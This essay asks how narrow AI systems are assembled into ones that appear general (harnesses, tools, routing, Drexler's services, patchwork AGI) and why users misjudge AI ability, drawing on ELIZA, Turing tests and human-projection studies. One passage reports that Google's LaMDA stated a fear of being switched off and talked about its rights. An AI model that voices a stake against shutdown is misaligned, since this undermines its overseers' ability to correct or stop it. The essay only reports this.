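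Other disagreements imply different predictions. If a model relies on coverage, its performance should drop sharply as tasks become less like its training data, and a few examples should help little. If it has general mechanisms, the decline should be gradual, and instructions with some practice should recover much of the loss. An examiner could test this by inventing a board game, giving the model a page of rules and twenty practice games, and then changing a rule. Learning efficiency can also be tested, because a slow learner and a fast one will perform differently on any new task with a deadline. Self-knowledge can be tested too. A commenter at Daily Nous observes that a professor can say roughly where her own answers are likely to be weak, and claims that a language model's errors are unpredictable. If so, the model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions should be as confident as its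 right ones.

The legal philosopher Brian Leiter, who runs Leiter Reports, gives an example that involves both kinds of dispute. He reports that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. Judges sometimes rule on grounds of policy or politics that they leave out of their written opinions, and the models have learned from the opinions. Leiter counts this difference against the models' intelligence, while another contributor calls it ignorance. Someone could test which it is by telling a model about the unwritten considerations and asking it to predict rulings in new cases. If its predictions then matched an experienced clerk's, it had lacked only information, but if it still reasoned like a student, it had lacked an ability.

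## How narrow parts are combined into systems that look general

Block's machine is too big to build, but developers can build a system that handles most requests and fails at unfamiliar ones. They do this by broadening narrow systems. They can train a model on more kinds of task, send each request to a specialized system, give the model tools and a memory, or write a harness for a particular job. Each method makes the system more competent, within limits.

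### Training on more kinds of task

A developer can teach a model a new kind of task with a loop:

1. The developer collects examples of the task, or asks a model to invent more of them.
2. The model attempts each example and writes out its reasoning.
3. A program checks the answers.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then starts again.

The loop can run through millions of tasks, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which develops his benchmark. After that much practice, almost any new question of the same kind is close to one the model has already worked through, so it hardly needs to adapt.

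The loop works only if the model's training already covers the subject and a program can tell right answers from wrong ones. ARC Prize (2025), reviewing that year's competition, judged that AI could reliably automate any task that met both conditions. Programming tasks often meet them because a computer can run the code to check it, whereas no program can check advice on whether to forgive a brother. Assembling the knowledge and the checking programs is also expensive, so coverage grows first where it is profitable. ARC Prize finds it strange that a model's reasoning depends on its knowledge of a field when a person's does not. This somewhat overstates the difference, since people also reason better about things they know, but most adults can at least start on a puzzle unlike any they have seen.

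The foundation's newest benchmark, also called ARC-AGI-3, tests this. It consists of 135 small puzzle games, 25 of them public, played on a grid of colored cells. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how few actions a player needs to complete each level. A player who needs ten times as many as a typical successful human scores 1 percent for that level.

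GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent on ARC-AGI-3's non-public games, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and found that the models often mistook an unfamiliar game for a familiar one, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted moves on the wrong rules. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while acting on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. That level could be passed despite this mistake, but the second required pushing and matching shapes, and the model never recovered.

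The limit has since moved a long way. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with a minimal harness and 99.9 percent with one that uses OpenAI's memory features. The model had not seen those games before, but it may have been trained on similar ones, because a developer can generate them.

### Sending each request to a specialist

A router is a program, often itself a language model, that reads each request and passes it to the specialist that seems best suited. The specialist might be a model trained on contracts, a chess engine or a weather service. The user sees a single text box. Cost is one reason to use this design. The Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good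 enough.

Routing makes the system as broad as its specialists combined, but no broader. If no specialist covers a request, the router can decline it or pass it to the closest specialist, which may give a fluent but wrong answer.

An invented example shows how hard this boundary can be to notice. Suppose the specialists cover 95 percent of the requests people make and succeed on 95 percent of those, while the system succeeds on 10 percent of the rest. Then:

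Overall success = (0.95 × 0.95) + (0.05 × 0.10) = 0.9075, or about 91 percent

Chance that 20 requests are all covered = 0.95^20 = 0.36, or 36 percent

More than a third of users who make 20 requests therefore never leave the covered area. Another 38 percent leave it exactly once.

A failure doesn't show where the covered area ends either. Out of 10,000 requests, 475 fail inside that area and 450 outside it, so a user who gets a bad answer cannot tell from that answer alone whether the system failed at something it usually does well or was given a task it can't do.

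If the developer adds specialists until they cover 99 percent of requests, overall success rises to 94 percent, and the chance that 20 requests all fall within the covered area rises to 82 percent. The system is broader and its boundary is harder to find, but it is no more adaptable, because it still succeeds on 10 percent of requests outside that area.

The calculation treats each request as an independent draw, but real users make similar requests repeatedly. A bookkeeper who asks about invoices all year may never make a request the system doesn't cover, while someone with an unusual job may make one every morning. The two will disagree about how general the system is, and both will have good evidence.

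### Tools, search and memory

To use a tool, a model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a search query or a few lines of code. The harness runs the request and adds the result to the model's context window, the text the model can take into account at once. The model then uses the result as it continues its response. A model that is unreliable at long division can therefore get exact answers, and one whose training ended last year can read today's news.

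A model can use files as memory. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness at Duke University that logs every action and the resulting board, and the model can search this log. They tested GPT-5.5 with different sets of tools on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, allowing at most 500 actions per game.

| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| No log, all tools | 24.0% |
| Log, reading only | 23.1% |
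| Log, reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Log, reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| Log, all tools | 41.2% |

The model did no better with a log it could only read than with no log at all. Most of the gain came when it could write programs to analyze the log, which makes sense because the log sometimes exceeded 300,000 lines. In one maze-like game, where the player moves two blocks at once, the model wrote programs that simulated the game and searched for routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100 percent in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2 percent without the log.

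The log added little in games where the current board shows nearly everything a player needs. Tools help a model only to the extent that it can tell when to use them and what to ask. Claude Code, for instance, failed to use its chess library. GPT-5.5 with the full log averaged 41.2 percent on a single attempt but 60.1 percent when Fox and colleagues counted the best of five attempts at each game. The same model with the same tools often found a solution in one run and missed it in another.

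### A harness fitted to the task

A general harness gives the model tools and lets it decide what to do with them. A fitted harness also contains its author's knowledge of the job, such as which steps to take, in what order, and which mistakes to look for.

Changing the harness can affect an agent's score more than changing the model. *SpatialBench* (2025) tests AI agents on data from spatial biology, which maps molecular activity to positions in a tissue. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 38.4 percent of the problems correctly with a basic harness, 48.1 percent in Claude Code and 61.7 percent in a harness built for the field. Replacing Opus 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code lowered the score by only three percentage points.

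On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of grid puzzles, a harness by Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31 to 54 percent and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Such harnesses make the model propose a solution, test it against the puzzle's examples, and try again. Poetiq reported similar gains with Claude Opus 4.5, so the harness was fitted more to the puzzles than to any one model. In late 2025, ARC Prize described such harnesses as domain-specific but expected more general ones to follow.

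The knowledge built into a harness for one task may not help with another. Instructions to begin by loading a gene-expression file, for example, are no help with a tax return. Tomašev and colleagues note that a harness which enforces one field's way of reasoning may even make the system worse at other things. In the extreme case, the harness completes the task by itself. ARC Prize has released a mock harness that, like a small version of Block's machine, scores 100 percent on the public games by replaying recorded human play.

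### Capability contortions

Tools and harnesses can also hide a missing ability. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such workarounds can create "a brittle illusion of general capability".

One such combination uses a long context window in place of lasting memory. A conversation does not normally change the model, so the model learns nothing permanent from it. But the window may be large enough to hold a company's entire codebase, and a programmer who supplies all of it gets answers like those of a colleague who has worked there for months. The programmer has to supply the text again next time and pay for the model to process it again. Performance also tends to deteriorate as the window fills, an effect known as context rot. Once the history outgrows the window, the harness has to drop or summarize something, and may lose a detail that seemed unimportant at the time but matters weeks later.

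In the other case, search makes up for unreliable recall. Language models sometimes invent facts when they answer from what they learned in training. A product can reduce this problem by searching a collection of documents and placing the relevant passages in the model's context window. The user sees a correct answer with a source and may conclude that the model knows the subject. The problem returns when no document contains the answer or the search finds the wrong document.

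Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure underlying abilities, so they switched off external tools for the memory tests, and GPT-5 scored zero. One objection is that people use tools too, and a doctor who keeps records is not faking a memory. It is also hard to say which aids count as contortions. A model that reasons step by step in writing uses its strength in language to compensate for weak logic, yet Hendrycks and colleagues ran GPT-5 in a mode that allows this. An aid can also become part of the model. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how step-by-step reasoning began as an outside technique for prompting GPT-3 before OpenAI built it into its o1 model.

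Removing the tools makes sense when evaluating the model, but not when evaluating the assembled system. A prospective buyer of the system still needs to know whether the workaround will keep working when the tasks change, and knowing whether the memory is inside the model or in a file doesn't answer that.

### Does the workaround carry over?

A better test is whether the workaround still helps on tasks that its builders did not foresee. An examiner would freeze the harness, ask people who had no part in building it to choose new tasks, and run the same model with and without the harness. A paper notebook passes this test for people because it is useful in almost any job. If a harness passes, the assembled system has gained something general, whatever the model lacks on its own. If the gain disappears on the new tasks, it came from the builders anticipating the original ones.

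ARC Prize ran something close to this test before it launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games (LS20, FT09 and VC33), then tried the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent without a harness and 97.1 percent with the one from Duke. On another game, BP35, it scored 0 percent with or without the harness.

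The workaround carried over almost perfectly to TR87 and not at all to BP35. Neither game was among the three used to build the harness, so this pair of scores doesn't quite show what *ARC-AGI-3* concludes, that performance on seen games does not carry over to unseen ones. Across all the public games, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the Duke harness at 50.2 percent. The two scores do show that success on one game reveals little about the next, since someone who had watched Opus 4.6 play TR87 would have had good reason to expect it to manage BP35.

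In September 2026, Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reported that a later model, Claude Opus 5, had completed every level of the public games, including BP35, with a harness that also kept a searchable log. The public games had been online for months by then, so they may have been in the newer model's training data. Still, the harness design cannot alone explain the earlier zero on BP35, since much the same design worked with a stronger model.

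There is better evidence that a searchable log is a general aid. Fox and colleagues, who include the builders of the original Duke harness, also tried the log on NetHack, a dungeon game that can take more than 10,000 actions and ends for good when the character dies. Each agent played the same dungeon five times in a row and kept its log between attempts. The score estimates the chance that a human who had got that far would go on to win. The log made little difference on the first attempt. After five attempts, GPT-5.6's best score averaged 24.5 percent with the log and 13.5 percent without it. For Kimi K3, a Chinese model, the averages were 11.3 and 5.1 percent. Fox and colleagues chose NetHack themselves, so this is not an independent test. But the game has little in common with grid puzzles, and the log contains only a record of what happened, with no strategy for either.

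Some models now also build their own aids. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra the Duke team's harness and a place to run code, the model wrote different software for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. This partly answers the worry about contortions. A model that writes a patrol simulator for a game its developers never described to it has shown some adaptability, just as a person does by starting a notebook because a new job requires one.

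A harness can also make a system look narrower than it is. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did badly at the puzzle games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

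ARC Prize used a plain harness because it reasoned that a future AGI should not need outside help designed for the task. But letting a model keep its own reasoning is hardly that kind of help, because it adds no outside knowledge of the games. A person who forgot their plan after every move would also do badly. ARC Prize now reports results with and without retained reasoning.

### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

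If narrow systems can be widened indefinitely, perhaps enough of them together would simply be a general intelligence. K. Eric Drexler developed this idea at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, calls it comprehensive AI services. A service is anything an AI system does for someone, such as translating text, recognizing speech or designing a part for an aircraft. His argument runs roughly as follows:

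1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks, a little at a time.
2. AI research and development consists of human tasks, so AI will come to automate that as well.
3. Automated development is itself a service. It takes a request for a capability and delivers a system that has it.
4. A collection of services that includes "the service of developing new services" can acquire any capability it lacks, and this is general intelligence.

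No part of the collection has to be a general agent. A translation service might draw on deep knowledge of chemistry and history, but would use it only to translate. A request that matches an existing service goes to that service, and any other request goes to the services that develop new ones.

This improves on simply adding specialists. In the invented example, success outside the covered area stayed at 10 percent however many specialists the developer added. In Drexler's collection, a request outside the covered area leads to a new specialist, so the covered area grows in response to requests. By the definition of adaptability used here, a collection that could do this without its builders' help would be adaptable, even if every other service in it were narrow.

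The argument is weakest at its first step, which Drexler labels a hypothesis. Learning an unfamiliar job is a human task, so assuming that AI will automate every human task includes assuming that it will automate this one, which leaves little to prove. Without that assumption, the generality of the whole collection depends on the development service, and the argument doesn't show that this service could be assembled from narrow parts. In 2019, Drexler expected fundamental innovations, and the choice of what an automated search should look through, to depend on human insight for some time.

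Automated development exists on a small scale. In *The Trinity* (2026), an agent's harness went through four rounds of self-improvement while the model, Claude Opus 5, stayed the same. Success on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 22.4 to 53.6 percent. A score showed which versions were better, and the improved harnesses also drew on lessons from five practice trials. Many unfamiliar jobs provide neither. A firm that wants help with a delicate merger, for example, has no program to grade the answer and can't attempt the merger five times first. When people have to supply the missing judgment, some of the collection's adaptability comes from them.

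Some definitions of AGI, like ARC Prize's, require a system to learn as efficiently as people do. A new employee may pick up a firm's filing system in a week. If a collection of narrow parts needs three months of development to produce a filing service, it can eventually do the work, but it would fall short of such a definition.

### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler as a forerunner, but they start from today's agents instead of a hypothesis about full automation. Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. Agents already have different tools and harnesses, so each can do things others can't. Cheap specialists draw customers away from expensive generalists, which encourages further specialization. Shared technical standards, such as the Model Context Protocol, let agents find and use one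 another's skills. Such a network could divide up and complete a task that no single agent could handle.

In one example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. Agent A receives the request and has Agent B search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and income from the filings, Agent D runs code to analyze the trends, and Agent A writes the summary.

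Combining agents in this way does more than routing each task to a single agent. A hundred specialists used one at a time cover a hundred kinds of task, but they can form 100^4, or 100 million, sequences of four steps. Most would be useless, but the builders don't have to foresee the useful ones. A network that regularly found the right sequence for tasks nobody had planned for would show evidence of adaptability as well as breadth.

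Long sequences are more likely to fail, though. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time and nothing catches the errors, a four-step sequence succeeds 81 percent of the time and a ten-step sequence only 60 percent. Checking can help if some agent can recognize a mistake.

More fundamentally, the financial report example does not show that a network of narrow agents could be generally intelligent. Agent A can divide up the report because financial reports have familiar parts and an agent happens to exist for each one. With an unfamiliar task, something in the network has to work out what the parts are and notice when no agent can do one of them, and those abilities are much of what general intelligence was supposed to provide. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a better coordinating agent might bring about the transition to general intelligence suddenly, or that it might happen without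 a coordinator as agents borrow and buy one another's skills. Neither suggestion explains how the network would gain an ability that none of its agents can contribute.

Tomašev and colleagues compare networks of narrow software agents to companies, which can do things that no single employee could. But companies cope with surprises partly because their employees are adaptable. Somebody notices that a problem is nobody's job and learns how to deal with it. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a group without adaptable members would cope. Brains are a better precedent because they are generally intelligent even though no single nerve cell is. Unintelligent parts can therefore make up a general intelligence if they are organized in the right way, but the example of brains doesn't show that a market in software agents would become organized that way. Tomašev and colleagues present the idea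 as a possibility that safety researchers should prepare for, not as a forecast.

They also suggest that people could recognize a patchwork AGI by whether the network routinely solves tasks that no single member can solve, across enough areas of thought. The financial report would count toward this, but developers prepare for exactly this sort of task. As with the test for harnesses, the network should also have to solve tasks that its builders did not foresee.

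Tomašev and colleagues concede that including people in the network arguably makes the idea of a patchwork AGI trivial, because a system that can hand any hard problem to a person will look general whatever its software can do. They would still count a network as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set its own objectives and gave people only narrow or physical jobs. An examiner would therefore have to record each time a person stepped in and whether the network or the person had defined the job.

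## Why users infer general ability from a few successes

Most users try a chatbot on a few tasks that matter to them and then have to guess what else it can do. They don't freeze the harness, introduce new tasks or record each time a person steps in, as an examiner can. Their lifetime of practice at guessing ability from a few examples has been almost entirely with other people.

### ELIZA

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a program called ELIZA that held typed conversations. In its best-known version it played a psychotherapist. ELIZA knew nothing about therapy or anything else, and produced its replies from rules attached to keywords. Weizenbaum's paper shows how it dealt with the sentence "It seems that you hate me":

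1. ELIZA scanned the sentence for keywords and found "you". When a sentence contained several keywords, the one with the highest rank won.
2. It tried a pattern belonging to that keyword: any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". The pattern cut the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
3. It put the third piece into a template and typed "What makes you think I hate you".

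If a user typed the word "always", ELIZA could reply "Can you think of a specific example?", which sounds perceptive whatever the complaint. If it found no keyword, it typed something like "Please go on" or went back to an earlier remark.

Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can pose as knowing almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. ELIZA could not ask with a purpose, so its apparent understanding came from the user's assumption that it did.

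Weizenbaum reported that some users were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. Others knew it was a program and still responded to it. In a 1976 book he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the program for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. He concluded that a short exposure could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". That seems too strong for the secretary, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary. ELIZA's users overrated its understanding of one conversation, but no one expected it to do unrelated tasks such as accounting. Their mistake was smaller than taking it for a general intelligence, but it came from the same generous interpretation of gaps in a program's replies.

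### Turing test experiments

A well-chosen persona gives judges more reasons to excuse a chatbot's mistakes. In 2014, at a University of Reading event in London, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman persuaded 10 of 30 judges that it was human after five-minute conversations. Its developers presented it as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa who wrote English as a second language, so judges could attribute its ignorance to his age and its odd sentences to his English.

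The organizers announced a pass because 33 percent exceeded their threshold of 30 percent. They took that threshold from Turing, who expected that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing was predicting progress, not setting a criterion for passing.

In a later experiment, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), judges talked to one partner at a time, either a person or a machine. With its best-performing prompt, GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7 percent of games, compared with 22 percent for ELIZA and 20 percent for GPT-3.5. Real people passed in only 66 percent, so judges often mistook people for machines.

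The same two researchers then ran the three-party version, first releasing the study in 2025 and publishing it in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2026. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. Each judge had five minutes to chat with a person and an AI at once on a split screen. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Some models received only a short explanation of the game. Others also received a persona prompt telling them to play an introverted young person well versed in internet culture and slang.

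The 73 percent mentioned earlier for GPT-4.5 was its score with the persona, and it means judges chose the model nearly three times as often as the real person. With the same persona, they picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56 percent of the time. Without the persona, the scores fell to 36 percent for GPT-4.5 and 38 percent for LLaMa. Judges picked ELIZA 23 percent of the time and GPT-4o 21 percent. In a replication with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations, GPT-5 with a persona scored 59 percent, LLaMa again scored 56 percent, and ELIZA fell to 17 percent.

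These Turing test scores are a poor guide to general ability. GPT-4o could translate, write programs and explain a tax form, yet it did no better on the test than a keyword program from the 1960s. A paragraph of instructions doubled GPT-4.5's score without teaching it a new subject. Most judges made small talk, and they tended to think a partner was human if it made typing mistakes, didn't know things or avoided formal language. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

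Passing the Turing test does show that a machine has a command of conversation that ELIZA lacked, since it must keep up a character for fifteen minutes while a suspicious stranger asks whatever comes to mind. Bergen cautioned that although the models could appear human, they might not be able to work out for themselves what that requires.

A more recent test suggests that they can. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the game description that human players received and asked it to write its own role instructions, adding only a rule about the length of its answers. They ran the test in Finnish, expecting the model to do worse in a language with less training text and a wide gap between formal and everyday speech. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times.

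Thirty-six games are too few to show that judges had no ability to tell the difference. Segersven and Henttonen subtract wrong verdicts from right ones and divide by the total, so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. The judges scored 0.03, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.36. The judges' reasons are more informative. In the 58 rounds where they went by language, such as slang or a missing comma, they scored −0.35, worse than guessing. They apparently expected a machine to write formally. In the 24 rounds where they probed for known weaknesses of language models, they scored 0.29, though this was just short of statistical significance.

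Whether a model passes depends partly on who is judging. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model used the slang and got the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. The medium also matters. In the spoken conversations of *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges answered correctly about 73 percent of the time.

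### Lemoine and LaMDA

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who knew he was talking to a program, told the Washington Post that the company's unreleased chatbot model LaMDA was sentient. Google had asked him to check whether it produced hateful language, and his conversations with it had moved on to its rights and its stated fear of being switched off. Google said the evidence did not support his claim and dismissed him that July.

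Lemoine was attributing a mind to LaMDA, which is different from attributing general ability to it. An animal or machine might have one without the other. A mouse, for example, presumably feels pain but cannot learn bookkeeping. In practice, though, the first belief leads to the second. Lemoine said that if he had not known what LaMDA was, he would have taken it for "a 7-year-old, 8-year-old kid that happens to know physics". Someone who thinks of a system as a bright child will also expect it to learn whatever a bright child can.

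### Human projection

People who understand what a chatbot is may still predict its performance as they would a person's. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. They start from how we judge one another. We assume that a person has some level of ability and a task has some level of difficulty, and that success is more likely when the person is more able or the task is easier.

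Under that assumption, some results reveal more than others. Suppose a teacher doesn't know whether a new pupil is strong or weak. In this invented example, strong pupils fail an easy problem 5 percent of the time and weak pupils 25 percent, so a failure multiplies the odds that the pupil is weak by five. Strong pupils fail a hard problem 60 percent of the time and weak pupils 90 percent, so a failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5. Solving the hard problem multiplies the odds that the pupil is strong by four (40 percent against 10), while solving the easy one hardly changes them.

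Inferring general ability from a few successes is sound reasoning about pupils, but it misleads when a problem's difficulty for people doesn't predict its difficulty for the machine. Dreyfuss and Raux measured the difficulty of 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test by the share of people who got each one wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82 percent correctly, compared with 67 percent for people, but its success had no correlation with how difficult people found the problems. It did worse than people on the problems that people found easy.

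Participants then predicted, for money, how either a random person or ChatGPT would do on a given problem. For every 10-percentage-point rise in human difficulty, their confidence in a person fell by 6.5 points and their confidence in ChatGPT by 3.2. The correct drop for ChatGPT was roughly zero. Participants evidently suspected that ChatGPT differed from a person, but they adjusted for only about half the difference. When they saw how ChatGPT had done on another problem, they also updated as the teacher would, losing more confidence after a failure on an easy problem and gaining more after a success on a hard one.

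Dreyfuss and Raux ran a further experiment to test whether experience corrects this. They built an easy set of problems, on which people succeeded 78 percent of the time, and a hard set, on which people succeeded 23 percent of the time. The AI succeeded 66 percent of the time on both. The best policy is to give the easy set to people and the hard set to the AI, which averages 72 percent, compared with 66 percent for using the AI for everything. Participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or the AI, saw the result each time, and then chose a final policy.

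| Final choice | AI with a name and humanlike manner | AI as a neutral "black box" |
|---|---|---|
| AI for both sets | 34% | 15% |
| Best policy | 55% | 73% |

Projection explains why people would settle on using the AI for everything. They take its success on hard problems as proof of high ability, so they expect it to do even better on easy ones. Participants saw only the results of whichever they picked, so someone who always picked the AI never learned how well people did. That could also explain why they kept using the AI, but it was equally true of both groups, so it cannot explain the difference between them. The groups were small (59 and 58 people), and more than a quarter of those who used the black box still missed the best policy.

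### The human generalization function

When people infer what else an AI can do from its successes, they consider which tasks seem related as well as how difficult the tasks are. Someone who sees an AI solve a physics problem may expect it to do arithmetic but draw no conclusion about Japanese literature. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) named this pattern of inference the human generalization function and set out to measure it in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*

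Vafa and colleagues drew questions from 79 tasks in two standard AI test collections, covering subjects from law to logic puzzles. A participant first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgments.

When pairs of questions were picked at random, people mostly didn't change their estimates. People do distinguish between subjects, which counts against the simplest account of why they overrate chatbots, that any success makes them expect success everywhere. Their inferences were regular enough that a small language model trained on the survey could predict them fairly well. It predicted that wrong answers would change people's estimates 46 percent of the time, and right answers 32 percent.

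A language model's abilities may not be grouped the way people group them. Meta's Llama-2 kept track of which positions the players in a soccer puzzle had swapped, then failed a puzzle with almost the same wording. People who had seen the first answer became more confident that the model would solve the second puzzle.

This is how a stronger model can do worse in use. On an ordinary test the examiner fixes the questions in advance, and the score is:

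Test performance = Σ p(x) × t(x), summed over all questions x

Here p(x) is the share of the test that question x makes up, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. In use, people decide what to ask:

Performance in use = Σ h(x) × t(x)

The share h(x) depends on what users believe the model can do, which depends on what they have seen it do. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. B can answer everything A can, so it can never score lower on a fixed test. But A's user soon sees its limits and gives it only arithmetic, while B's user sees it handle advanced calculus and trusts it with all mathematics, including the single-variable calculus it cannot do.

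If the work divides equally among the three subjects, all of A's answers are right and a third of B's are wrong, but B still gives twice as many right answers as A. B is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less harm than a right one does good.

Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models by varying how heavily wrong answers counted. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569 out of 1, for a user who relies on a model whenever success seems more likely than not. For a user who requires 99 percent confidence, which implies that a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392.

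The evidence for that reversal is weak. The first and last scores differ by 0.013, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the calculation uses the trained model's predictions of what people would think. Because errors are weighted so heavily, the score also depends almost entirely on how confident people would be about questions the AI gets wrong. That confidence was a little over 60 percent for both GPT-4 and Alpaca. GPT-4 gets far fewer questions wrong, so it might still do less damage in total. There is stronger evidence that people could hardly tell where GPT-4 would fail, and that its greater ability did not make its limits easier to see.

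### The general intelligence bias

In at least one experiment, people expected an AI to have fewer odd strengths and weaknesses than a person. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 online workers answered sets of 12 trivia questions on the history of art, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an "AI system". Kelly and colleagues had matched the two kinds of partner so that their real scores on each topic were about the same.

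Participants who never saw their partner's results rated a human partner 0.8 points above themselves and an AI partner 3 points above. Those who did see the results corrected most of this within four to six sets. But even after 16 sets, they rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points higher than human partners who had done equally well.

Participants also expected an AI's scores on the four topics to rise and fall together much more than a person's. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. Participants still noticed that the AI was better at some topics than others, but underestimated the differences. A statistical model with a separate perceived ability for each topic fitted their estimates better than a model with only one.

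The expectation has some basis, since the profiles of workplace abilities described earlier suggest that a model that beats another at writing will probably beat it at planning too. But someone deciding what to use a single chatbot for needs to know which tasks it does well and which it does badly, and a comparison between models doesn't show that. The trivia experiment is also limited evidence, because it dates from January 2023, when few people had much experience of chatbots, and covers only one kind of task.

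A newer experiment came closer to ordinary use, where one assistant does several different jobs. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 people ten rounds each of spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures, in varying order. They scripted the AI's answers to be right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel and 90 percent on pictures. In each round, participants decided whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer.

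Participants partly carried their estimates of the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next about 3 points higher. At that rate, someone who finished the picture questions believing the AI was 90 percent accurate would begin the grammar task with an estimate 18 points higher than someone who finished another task with an estimate of 30 percent. Participants then revised their estimates slowly, by about half as much after each result as their own stated assumptions implied.

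Biswas and colleagues are too strict in regarding any carryover as irrational. All three tasks used the same system, so its performance on one is at least weak evidence about the others. Some people may also give high ratings whatever the task. The 3-point figure partly allows for that, and an analysis that doesn't gives 4.3. Still, the carried-over impression was unhelpful here, since the AI's accuracy on one task was unrelated to its accuracy on the next.

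Participants in these experiments knew when the AI had failed, but users often miss failures or blame themselves for them. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), which cites the general intelligence bias, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues watched 20 people at a university use Microsoft's Copilot assistant to look up a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. When Copilot didn't return what they wanted, participants frequently blamed their own prompt and supposed that better wording would have worked. Sometimes it would have, but a user who always blames the prompt will never learn which tasks the assistant cannot do.

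### Underestimation

The same habits make people underrate AI. People who assume that an AI able to do hard tasks can also do easy ones will see failure on an easy task as a sign that it can't do hard ones. Someone who sees a chatbot miscount the letters in a word may decide not to trust it with a contract, though the two tasks have little in common for a language model.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData that answers questions about pregnancy and young children. Most of its answers are useful, but it sometimes misreads a question and answers a different one. They collected pairs of such failures that parents had rated as equally useless, but in which one mistake was more understandable than the other. Asked which car seat to buy, for example, a chatbot might explain where in the car to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer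 helps, but a person could conceivably have made the first mistake.

About 450 current or expectant parents saw the understandable failures, and about as many saw the strange ones. The drop in confidence in the chatbot, Dewey, was 80 percent larger in the second group. At the end, 49 percent of the first group chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39 percent of the second. Few went on to use it: 3.3 percent of the first group and 1.3 percent of the second.

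Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that projection turned people away from a good product. Yet strange mistakes may even be preferable to near misses. A parent who asks about car seats and reads about baby food knows at once that something has gone wrong, but might accept a reply that comes close to answering the question and doesn't.

Kelly and colleagues found a similar effect among participants whose AI partner was weak at trivia. After the first round of results, these participants lowered their estimates by about the same amount on all four topics, even though their first estimates for mathematics and video games had been too low on average.

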